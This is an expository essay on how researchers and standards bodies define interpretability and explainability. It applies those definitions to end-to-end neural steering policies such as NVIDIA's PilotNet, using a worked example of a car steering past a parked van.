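# Definitions of interpretability and explainability, and what they require of a driving policy that outputs steering commands

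## What a steering policy computes, and what "why did it steer?" can mean

A driving policy is a function that turns what a car senses into an action. In end-to-end driving, the policy is a trained neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a steering command or a short planned path, with no hand-written rules in between. People who build, regulate or ride in such cars may want to know why the car steered as it did. Researchers use the words "interpretability" and "explainability" for what would answer that question, but they do not agree on what either word means. They also developed most of their definitions for classifiers, programs that choose between categories such as "cat" and "dog". A steering network instead outputs a number many times a second, and each number changes how the car moves and therefore what the next image shows.

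### One image in, one number out

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) formally defines a policy as a rule that maps each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. Many steering networks are a simpler case, in which the state is the camera image and the same image always produces the same command.

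A neural network is a function built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is close to the desired one.

The classic steering network is PilotNet, which a group at NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. Its forerunners include ALVINN, the tiny network Dean Pomerleau used to steer a vehicle in 1989, and DAVE, a radio-controlled car that later drove itself through junk-filled terrain, crashing about every 20 metres. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the version for real roads. It takes one image from a forward-facing camera and computes the curvature of the car's path, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The group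 preferred 1/r to r because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas the curvature passes through zero. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) points out that curvature is also the same for a given turn in any car, whereas the steering-wheel angle varies from one model to another.

PilotNet has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values in a fixed way. Five convolutional layers follow. Each slides small grids of weights across its input, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to the one output. The whole network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, which is very small by present standards.

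Regression means computing a number on a continuous scale, while classification means choosing from a list, usually by scoring each entry. Tampuu and colleagues note that a designer can also treat steering as classification by dividing the range of steering angles into bins and having the network choose one. A classifier that labels a picture of a dog "cat" has made a mistake, whereas a steering network that outputs 0.011 where a human driver steered 0.012 is off by 0.001. Whether that difference matters depends on the speed and on how much room there is.

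PilotNet's training target was whatever the human driver had done. This method, training a policy to reproduce recorded human actions, goes by the name of behaviour cloning. By March 2016 the group had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, sampled them at ten per second, and included extra frames from curves to counter a bias towards driving straight. Training then adjusted the weights to make the mean squared error small:

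(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − cᵢ)²

Here f is the network, xᵢ is the i-th image, cᵢ is the curvature the driver steered at that moment, and N is the number of images.

Because errors are squared, an error of 0.002 adds only a hundredth as much to the sum as an error of 0.02, so getting a slight correction within the lane wrong matters far less than misjudging a corner. When the recordings contain different responses to similar images, the sum is smallest if the policy outputs their average. If half the drivers steered 0.012 and the other half 0.010, the output with the lowest squared error is 0.011, which none of them chose. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that regression on recorded paths can penalise a valid alternative and blend several sensible manoeuvres into one.

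### A van on a left-hand bend

Consider an invented example, with numbers that would suit an ordinary car on an ordinary road. The policy is a network of PilotNet's type. The car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) round a left-hand bend, and a parked van on the right sticks out half a metre into the lane. The policy outputs a steering command of 0.012 per metre. Removing only the van from the image changes the output to 0.010. Positive values mean left in this example, whereas NVIDIA's 2016 paper uses the opposite sign.

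| | With the van | Van removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (per metre) | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Turning radius | 83 m | 100 m | 17 m |
| Angle of the front wheels | 1.92° | 1.60° | about 0.3° |
| Sideways movement after one second | 1.35 m | 1.13 m | about 22 cm |

The wheel angle is the arctangent of the wheelbase (the distance between the axles, assumed to be 2.8 m) times the curvature, if the tyres do not slip. The sideways movement is the car's distance from the straight line along which it was pointing, which is roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance travelled, here 15 m.

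Both commands turn the car left because the road goes left. They differ by only a third of a degree at the wheels, but that difference shifts the car by 22 cm, a large part of the half metre by which the van intrudes.

That figure also assumes that the difference lasts a full second, which was thirty consecutive commands at PilotNet's 30 frames per second. Over a single command, which lasts a thirtieth of a second, the difference moves the car an extra quarter of a millimetre and turns it an extra 0.06 degrees. People who ask why the car steered round the van are almost always asking about a series of commands.

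### Each command changes the next image

Each of those thirty commands is computed from a different image. As the car edges left, the van and the lane markings shift in the camera's view. The network is therefore operating in a closed loop, in which its earlier outputs affect the images it receives later.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recordings of human drivers, who mostly keep near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images taken from anywhere else. When the cloned policy makes a small error and drifts, it reaches a view for which it has hardly any training examples, and its next output is likely to be worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such errors accumulate until the learner's course diverges from the expert's.

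NVIDIA added the missing views to its training data. Two extra cameras, mounted left and right of the central one, recorded the road from off-centre, and the group warped images to simulate further shifts and rotations. For each altered image, they replaced the driver's actual command with one that would return the car to the desired position and heading within two seconds. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts anything that rises above the road. The group mention cars, poles, trees and buildings, and a parked van would be distorted too. They judged that the distortion did no great harm to training.

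*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later history of the project, describes an early trial in which a small wheeled robot followed a bicycle path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. The group suspected that the network could recover from being off-centre but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated images to the training set, the robot stayed on the path.

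Closed-loop operation also complicates testing. An open-loop test compares the network's outputs with a human's on recorded images, without moving a car. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive a real or simulated car. Tampuu and colleagues report an experiment with 45 driving models in which the mean squared error on recordings correlated only weakly (r = 0.39) with success in closed-loop driving, while the mean absolute error correlated more strongly (above 0.6). So a network can match the human's outputs closely and still drive badly. The 2016 group ran closed-loop tests in a simulator that re-rendered recorded video as if the network had been steering, and counted a human intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre.

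### What driving models output now

Few recent driving models output only a steering command. PilotNet originally did, but by 2020 it instead output a trajectory, a path ahead of the car that a separate controller then followed. Bojarski and colleagues give their reasons for the change in the 2020 history. A steering angle alone does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and its sideways slope. The angle at one moment does not show where the car will go next. A steering angle is also hard to combine with a separate system for detecting obstacles.

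In their survey of work up to June 2026, Guan and colleagues write that trajectories are the dominant interface in end-to-end research, partly because engineers can check a path for collisions or road departures before the car follows it.

Some of these models still compute the path by regression, while others choose it from a set of candidates. In *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the designers fix a large vocabulary of possible trajectories in advance, the network scores each one for the current scene, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Other models don't take their candidates from a fixed list. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes GTRS, which generates them afresh, and iPad, which refines a small set of proposals step by step. The scores typically cover collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. *Closing the Navigation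 Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this use of scored candidates as replacing direct regression with classification-based training, which brings part of the driving problem back towards the kind of choice that most explanation methods were designed for.

Some recent models still predict curvature. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which also writes out its reasoning in words, predicts 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and adds them up into a path of about six seconds. The planner in *AutoE2E* (2026) also outputs 64 such pairs. *Alpamayo-R1*'s list of driving decisions includes the maneuver in the example under the name "in-lane nudge", a temporary offset within the lane to gain clearance from an obstruction.

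Once the policy has planned a path, a controller turns it into commands. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the controller computes a sequence of commands that would track the path and applies the first, and the policy then receives a new image and plans again. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), for instance, the network outputs 20 points along the route in one variant, and a PID controller steers by aiming at a point a varying distance ahead. A PID controller is a standard formula that reacts to the size, history and rate of change of an error.

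"Why this steering command?" therefore has two parts: why the policy planned this path, and why the controller turned the path into this curvature. The second part can determine whether an object affects the command. Suppose a planner sends the car round the van on a path that is 22 cm left of the lane centre at 15 m ahead and back in the centre at 30 m. A simple geometric controller steers along the circular arc that reaches a chosen point on the path. If it aims at the point 15 m ahead, it commands a curvature of 0.012. If it aims 30 m ahead, it commands 0.010, and the van has no effect on the present command, even though the planned path is the same.

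Real systems show the same sensitivity. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which retuning the controller alone improved driving considerably, and Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the policy. Wang and colleagues replace the hand-tuned controller with a learned one, which leaves two trained stages to explain. The van example uses a policy that outputs curvature directly, so that there is only one trained stage.

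### Five questions in one

Even with one stage, "why did it steer like that?" is not a single question.

Someone who asks "why did it steer?" may want to know which parts of the image the output of 0.012 depended on: the van, its shadow, the lane markings, the kerb or the far end of the bend. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on this question from NVIDIA's group, presents a method for highlighting influential regions of the image.

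The answer also depends on what the command is compared with. "Why 0.012 rather than 0.010?" is a question about a van, while "why 0.012 rather than zero (straight ahead)?" is mostly a question about a bend. Someone who asks only "why 0.012?" leaves the listener to guess the comparison, and a numerical output has no short list of alternatives to guess from.

An engineer looking for a fault may instead want to know the steps by which the layers turned pixels into that number. PilotNet's designers intended the convolutional layers to extract features of the road and the last three layers to act as the controller. They acknowledge in the 2016 paper that, because all the layers were trained together, there is no clean division between feature extraction and control.

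A passenger who asks "why did it steer?" probably wants to know the purpose. For a human driver, the natural answer would be "to leave the van some room". It is less clear that this answer applies to a cloned policy. PilotNet's training loss measures only how far its steering is from the recorded steering, and has no term for room or for vans. The answer is easier to justify for a model that scores candidate trajectories for collisions, since its designers did write something like that purpose into the training.

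Finally, the question may be about what in the training data or procedure made the network respond to vans in this way. Perhaps the recorded drivers steered well clear of parked vehicles. The choice of training target also matters. NVIDIA's group first trained the trajectory version of PilotNet on the paths that human drivers took, found that it drove poorly, and switched to the centre line of the lane as marked by human labellers. Unlike a driver's path, the centre line doesn't bend round a parked van. Tampuu and colleagues note that even with the same data, a different presentation order or different starting weights can produce a policy that drives in a qualitatively different way.

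## What it means for a model to be interpretable

Papers on machine learning often call one model interpretable and another a black box without defining either term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that authors used "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, and concluded that a claim about a model's interpretability means little until its author defines the term. Three controllers that all output a curvature show how much the definitions differ.

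### Three ways to compute a curvature

Pure pursuit is the usual name for the geometric controller in the earlier planner example, which steers along a circular arc to a target point on the path. The software picks the target at a set distance d ahead of the car, the look-ahead distance, and measures the angle a between the car's heading and the straight line to the target. If the arc starts along the car's present heading and has radius r, that line has length d = 2r sin(a), and therefore

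curvature = 1/r = 2 sin(a)/d

Suppose the path follows the left-hand bend and takes no account of the parked van. With d = 12 m and sin(a) = 0.06, the target lies 72 cm left of the line of the car's current heading, and the curvature is 2 × 0.06 / 12 = 0.010 per metre.

A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes/no tests. A tree for driving could take measured quantities as inputs, such as the car's speed, its distance from the lane centre, the radius of the bend and the gap to the nearest parked vehicle. Each test compares one quantity with a threshold and leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the tree's output, a curvature. If every path contains eleven tests, the tree has 2,047 tests and 2,048 leaves.

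The remaining controller is a neural network of PilotNet's size.

| | Pure pursuit | Decision tree | PilotNet-sized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | position of a target point | a few measured quantities | camera image |
| Stored numbers | 2 (the factor 2 and the 12 m) | 4,095 (one per node) | about 250,000 |
| Steps to compute one command | 3 | 11 | at least 250,000 |

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

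Lipton uses "transparency" for an understanding of how a model works, and he distinguishes three kinds.

A model is simulatable if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". Lipton suggests that the person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the term in much the same way but specify that the person must belong to the intended audience for the interpretation. Anyone with a calculator can simulate pure pursuit. For the network, a person working at one step per second and using each of its 250,000 weights once would need nearly three days to produce a command that the car replaces after a thirtieth of a second. The calculation would actually take longer, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image.

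It is harder to say whether the tree is simulatable. Lipton observes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf, and suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on total size and the other on path length. Lipton therefore denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable just because of their type, and says that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network. With the tree here, a person can work out a single command from eleven comparisons in less than a minute, but will have seen only one of 2,048 paths. The tree has 4,095 adjustable numbers, while a network with four inputs, five hidden units and one output has only 31.

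A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Pure pursuit is decomposable, and so is the tree if its inputs are measured quantities, because a test such as "gap to the nearest parked vehicle below 1.2 m" needs no further explanation. A tree of the same size trained on raw pixels would not be decomposable, because a typical test would be "pixel in row 40, column 112 darker than 0.43". An individual weight deep inside PilotNet has no intuitive explanation either, although researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for larger parts of a network that do.

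Lipton warns that even a readable parameter can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. The weight on "parked van" in a linear steering model could also change sign if an engineer added the car's clearance from the van as an input.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton writes that nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. Pure pursuit involves no training, so this property does not apply to it. Algorithmic transparency matters more to an engineer who is about to retrain the policy and wants to know whether the new version will drive like the old one than to a passenger who wants to know why the car steered as it did.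 It would not explain a particular steering command of 0.012.

Lipton also recognises post-hoc interpretability, which many authors prefer to call explainability. It consists of useful information about a trained model, which need not reveal how the model works. His examples include verbal explanations, visualisations and lists of similar cases. PilotNet can be interpretable in this sense without being transparent in any of the other senses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for designing interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

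Researchers still use Lipton's categories. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets and assign each to one of his three kinds of transparency. They list decision trees and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and nearest-neighbour methods under algorithmic transparency. They assign these labels before the size of the trained model is known, which fits poorly with Lipton's point about deep trees. They partly make up for this by using tree size and sparsity (few non-zero parameters) as proxies for interpretability, and they say that no objective comparison across types of model is available. All their datasets are tables of named quantities, so their results are relevant to a controller like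 the tree, which receives measurements, but much less so to one that receives pixels.

### Understanding, causes and prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition doesn't require anyone to follow the model's calculation. If an engineer can truthfully tell a passenger that PilotNet steers further left when a vehicle intrudes from the right, the network is interpretable to that extent. The definition depends on what counts as an explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". It also depends on who the human is, since 2 sin(a)/d is understandable only to someone who remembers some trigonometry.

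*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller treats "explainability" as a synonym. He counts any output of an AI system as a decision, so the definition covers a steering command such as a curvature.

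This definition can favour the network over the tree. Removing the van from the image lowers the network's output from 0.012 to 0.010, so an observer can learn a cause of part of the command without looking at the weights. Suppose the tree also outputs 0.012, and one of the eleven tests on the path concerned the car's speed. If the other branch of that test also leads to 0.012, the speed made no difference, but an observer who reads only the path may list it as a cause. The observer can discover the mistake only by following the other branch.

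Kim and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's decisions" (cited in Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020, *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*). Prediction is easier to measure than understanding, but a person can predict a policy well while knowing nothing about how it works, as a passenger who has commuted in the car for a month might. Behaviour cloning makes this especially likely, because an experienced driver can predict many of the policy's commands by imagining how they would steer. Such success is evidence that the training worked, but only weak evidence that the driver understands the policy. A useful prediction test would have to include scenes in which the policy steers differently from a person.

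### How close must a guess be?

People trying to predict a model's output can't guess a curvature to six decimal places, so whoever runs the test must choose how much error to allow, and the result depends on that choice. No tolerance is needed when the output is a category, because a guess is either right or wrong.

Suppose a guess counts as correct if it differs from the policy's output by at most 0.002 per metre. Someone who wrongly believes that the policy ignores vans will guess 0.010 with or without the van and be marked correct both times. A tolerance of 0.0005 would catch the mistake. That tolerance corresponds to about 6 cm of sideways movement after one second at 15 m/s, but 22 cm at 30 m/s, so a fixed tolerance is stricter at lower speeds. Small errors also add up over time. If a person's guesses are always 0.001 too low, the car they imagine will be about a metre away from the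 real one after three seconds at 15 m/s.

Even a strict tolerance may not show whether someone understands what affects the steering. Suppose one person guesses 0.015 with the van and 0.013 without it, while another guesses 0.011 both times. The second person is closer in both cases, with errors of 0.001 instead of 0.003, but only the first knows what the van does to the steering. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest two tasks, among others, that could distinguish these people. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they state what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. For a steering policy, people could be asked what would have to change for the command to be 0.010, and "remove the van" would be a correct answer.

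### What happened when researchers tested people

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested how well people can simulate formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas from arithmetic operations, powers, roots, sines and cosines, and put them into an online survey. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. Four questions tested simulatability by asking for the output or the correct graph, and four tested decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes. Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The survey drew 334 responses, with 2,672 answers in total, from students and staff at the researchers' institutes and from Reddit and Twitter users.

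The researchers multiplied the proportion of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a linear model to the result:

score (%) = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sine, and n₃ is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation directly contains another, as in the sine of a square root. Nesting lowers the score most. Pure pursuit has ℓ = 6, n₁ = 3, n₂ = 1 (a sine) and n₃ = 0, so it scores 79.1 − 1.2 − 1.5 − 3.4 = 73.0, close to the maximum.

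That score is only a rough guide. The model accounts for about half of the variation in held-out data (R² = 0.545), with a mean error of 26 per cent. The options in the survey were also far apart. In one example, a formula's output is −41 and the alternatives are −20.5, −410 and 410, so anyone whose estimate falls between about −31 and −225 can pick the right answer. With the same spacing, the alternatives to the command of 0.012 would be 0.006, 0.12 and −0.12, and a person who had overlooked the van and estimated 0.010 would still choose correctly.

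Virgolin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that suits steering better. It measured the absolute difference between people's estimates and a linear model's output, so small errors counted less than large ones.

The results are less encouraging for neural networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two studies of saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image said to influence the output most. In one, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the other, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images. Neither study involved steering, but they show that people can look at an explanation of a network and still be unable to predict what it will do.

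### Accuracy and relevance

Murdoch and colleagues shift attention from the model to the information that people extract from it. In the published version of their paper, *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (2019), they define interpretable machine learning as "the extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model" about relationships in the data or relationships that the model has learned. They judge an interpretation by three criteria:

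- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its chosen problem.

Pure pursuit, with a target on the lane centre, shows why a readable model is not enough. The formula describes the controller completely and exactly, so its descriptive accuracy is perfect. But suppose it outputs 0.010 in a scene where human drivers steer 0.012 to clear the van. An engineer who reads the formula would learn exactly how the controller works, but not how to pass a parked vehicle. The tree has the opposite problem, because a printout of all 4,095 nodes would describe it exactly but be useless to a passenger.

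Descriptive accuracy depends on the interpretation method, so two methods could describe the same network with different accuracy. Predictive accuracy depends on which errors are counted. If a parked van appears in one image out of a hundred, a policy that ignores vans but matches the human driver everywhere else has a mean absolute error of only 0.00002 across all images.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) address this problem in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, which makes the three criteria from the 2019 paper, co-written by Yu, the first of five tiers for grading interpretation methods. Predictive accuracy must now be reported using several measures, such as worst-case error, and separately for important subgroups. For a steering policy, one subgroup could be images with parked vehicles. A higher tier requires stability, meaning that similar inputs to the same model should produce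 similar interpretations. This is demanding at thirty images a second, because a method that attributes the steering to the van in one frame and the kerb in the next would fail even if the steering hardly changed. Sanchez and Yu demonstrate their scheme mainly on biological data, and methods that pass there may not pass for steering.

### A readable formula with an opaque input

In an end-to-end system, the target point for pure pursuit may come from a neural network. Suppose the network places it 12 m ahead. The target is 86 cm to the left of the car's heading line with the van in view and 72 cm without it. The curvatures are 0.012 and 0.010, the same as before.

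The one-line steering law makes the last step of this system interpretable, but the system as a whole is not simulatable, because a person would still have to work through the network to get the target from the image. The law fully accounts for how a 14 cm shift in the target changes the curvature by 0.002, but not for why the target shifted. A person who knows the target can predict the command exactly, but one who has only the image can predict it no better than with PilotNet.

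The formula has some benefit. In the 2019 preprint, Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if people can interpret a meaningful part of its working independently, and this system qualifies. An engineer can also draw the target point on the road and inspect it. If the car steers badly, the engineer can see whether the network misplaced the target or whether the look-ahead distance was unsuitable. A claim that such a system is interpretable should therefore state where the readable part begins, which here is at the target point, after the step that the van affected.

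### Why require interpretability at all?

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness in how people specify a problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want a system to meet criteria beyond its measured performance, such as safety and fairness.
2. For complex tasks, nobody can write these criteria out completely. Engineers may be unable to list every test that the safe operation of a semi-autonomous car requires.
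3. Training and testing can use only what somebody has written down, so a system may score well and still violate one of the criteria.
4. If people have an explanation of the system's reasoning, they can check that reasoning against criteria they could not write down.
5. Where such violations would matter, the system should therefore be interpretable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a distance measurement and account for it, but can't quantify a missing criterion.

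Steps 1 to 3 fit a cloned steering policy well. Ignoring the van adds exactly as much to the training error as misjudging an empty bend by the same 0.002, although the first mistake might end in a collision and the second would probably go unnoticed. Lipton similarly attributes the demand for interpretability to the mismatch between training objectives and the real consequences of using a system.

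Step 4 is the weakest because the explanation has to be accurate and its readers have to recognise the fault. Murdoch and colleagues describe a case in which both conditions held. Researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. It was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input plus terms for pairs of inputs, so the researchers could examine each contribution on its own. They found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma are actually at higher risk, but more of them had survived because the hospitals had treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients lower priority. The researchers could find this fault because asthma was one of the model's 46 named inputs, whereas PilotNet has no input named "van" whose curve an engineer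 could inspect.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the term "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination. Treating it as the goal hides other ways they might reach those ends. She has a point about steering. To check that a car leaves parked vehicles enough room, engineers can measure the clearance in simulation without explaining the policy. Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept part of this, since they too value interpretability as a way of checking other properties. But they would reply, as in step 2, that engineers can measure clearance only if somebody has thought of it. In the pneumonia case, for example, the researchers found the problem with asthma by inspecting the model's curves.

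A related objection is that enough testing makes interpretability unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences and those thoroughly studied and validated in real use. They include aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation. A steering policy with a long enough record on the road might qualify for the same exemption. But that record covers only one version of the policy in the conditions where it was driven, and retraining produces a different function. Explanations can be just as limited, since an explanation of how the policy passed one van covers no more situations than a test with one van. Only an account of the policy's general behaviour would cover more, and that is the hardest kind of explanation to obtain for a network of PilotNet's size.

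Human drivers are not transparent either. Lipton points out that people have none of his three kinds of transparency, and that the process by which they explain their actions may differ from the one that produced them. Society still licenses them after a short test. One reason to treat networks differently comes from Lipton's discussion of trust. If a model makes mistakes only where people also make them, handing it control has no expected downside, but a model that fails on inputs people handle easily may always need supervision. Image networks can fail this way, for example when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A driving examiner can learn a lot about a candidate in twenty minutes because the candidate sees and reacts much as other people do, but the examiner cannot assume this of a network.

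## How explainability is told apart from interpretability

An engineer can read the pure-pursuit formula, but needs a separate procedure to find out why PilotNet steered as it did. Many authors would therefore call pure pursuit interpretable and PilotNet, at best, explainable. Others distinguish the two terms differently, swap them, or treat them as synonyms, so a requirement that a steering system be "explainable" can mean different things.

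### Authors who treat the words as synonyms

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing. They were reviewing how researchers evaluate explanation methods, starting from 606 conference papers, and did not want to exclude work for using one term rather than the other. They also note that people who distinguish the terms disagree about how they differ. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a difference between models whose mechanism people can see and models that supply explicit descriptions of their decisions, but then use the terms interchangeably.

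Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms people can understand. They write f for the model, x for the input and e for the explanation method, so e(f(x)) explains a single output and e(f) explains the whole model. The statement that removing the van lowers PilotNet's command from 0.012 to 0.010 is an example of e(f(x)). When a model is readable by design, as pure pursuit is, e = f because the model is its own explanation. The notation therefore distinguishes PilotNet from pure pursuit without separate terms for explainability and interpretability.

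### Four ways to draw the line

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer. They describe explainability as active, covering any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. A sentence generated alongside the steering command fits this description of explainability well. A saliency map fits less well, because an engineer computes it and PilotNet steers the same way without it. The paper still counts post-hoc techniques as explainability, and attributes interpretability to the model's design. It is not entirely consistent, since it also defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active.

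Rudin separates models that people can understand directly from black boxes that need a second model to explain them. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. For example, a designer could constrain a steering model so that it never steers less to the left as a vehicle intrudes further from the right. A black box may be a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a proprietary one, so even pure pursuit, a simple geometric steering rule, becomes a black box if a supplier sells it in a sealed unit.

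In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues instead judge each explanation on two scales. Interpretability is how well people can understand it, and completeness is how accurately it describes how the system works. A list of every operation and all 250,000 or so parameters would be a perfectly complete explanation of PilotNet, but nobody could understand it. Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging an explanation method by how it performs across the whole range, from the most interpretable explanations to the most complete. For the van, the range might start with "there was a van", continue with "the van added 0.002 to the curvature" and then a description of how the command varies with the van's position, and end with the complete list of weights.

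In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) apply this scheme to camera-based driving models trained by behaviour cloning. They define explainability as interpretability combined with completeness, so interpretability is part of explainability. They treat faithfulness separately, and warn that developers may choose or tune post-hoc explanations to persuade users instead of describing the model's process accurately.

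Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote three conflicting pairs of definitions from other papers before proposing their own. In theirs, explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, while interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. The pure-pursuit formula would therefore be highly interpretable to a control engineer but not to most passengers. Neither definition requires the insights to be true of the model. A passenger might find "it moved left for the van" sensible even if PilotNet had actually responded to the van's shadow. Saeed and Omlin call the distinction less than ideal.

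### "How" and "why" change places

Some authors try to separate the terms by using interpretability for why a model produced an output and explainability for how. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) treats the "why" as relating the output to the inputs and the "how" as describing the internal procedure. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) similarly contrasts looking at a model (interpretability) with looking inside it (explainability). On this usage, someone who knows that the van changed PilotNet's command has an interpretation of the network, and someone who can follow the change through the network's nine layers has an explanation.

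Many people who work with these methods use the words the other way round. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language-processing systems between December 2023 and September 2024. The participant list has ten from industry and five from universities, although the paper elsewhere gives nine and six.

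Seven of the 15 people said the terms were interchangeable. Ten took explainability to mean explaining a model's output, whatever its inner workings, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of any specific output. At least two people must therefore have called the terms interchangeable while giving explainability its own meaning. Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners used the terms more consistently than researchers did.

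The group contacted 94 experts, and those who agreed to talk may not be typical. Most of the applications they described were classification tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists disagree, but it can't show how common each usage is, especially among people who build driving systems.

### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms as Rogha does. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of the system's intended purpose. It links the first to the question of "how" and the second to the question of "why". For the van, "to leave it some room" would be an answer to "why" if the designers intended the policy to leave room.

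An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), sets out what an explainable system should do:

- It should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The intended users should be able to understand them.
- The explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced the output.
- The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

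The second and third principles treat whether an explanation is understood and whether it is true as separate questions, which Saeed and Omlin's definitions do not. The fourth requires more than explaining a command that the policy has already given. To meet it, PilotNet would have to detect views unlike those in its training data, and a saliency map would not give it that ability.

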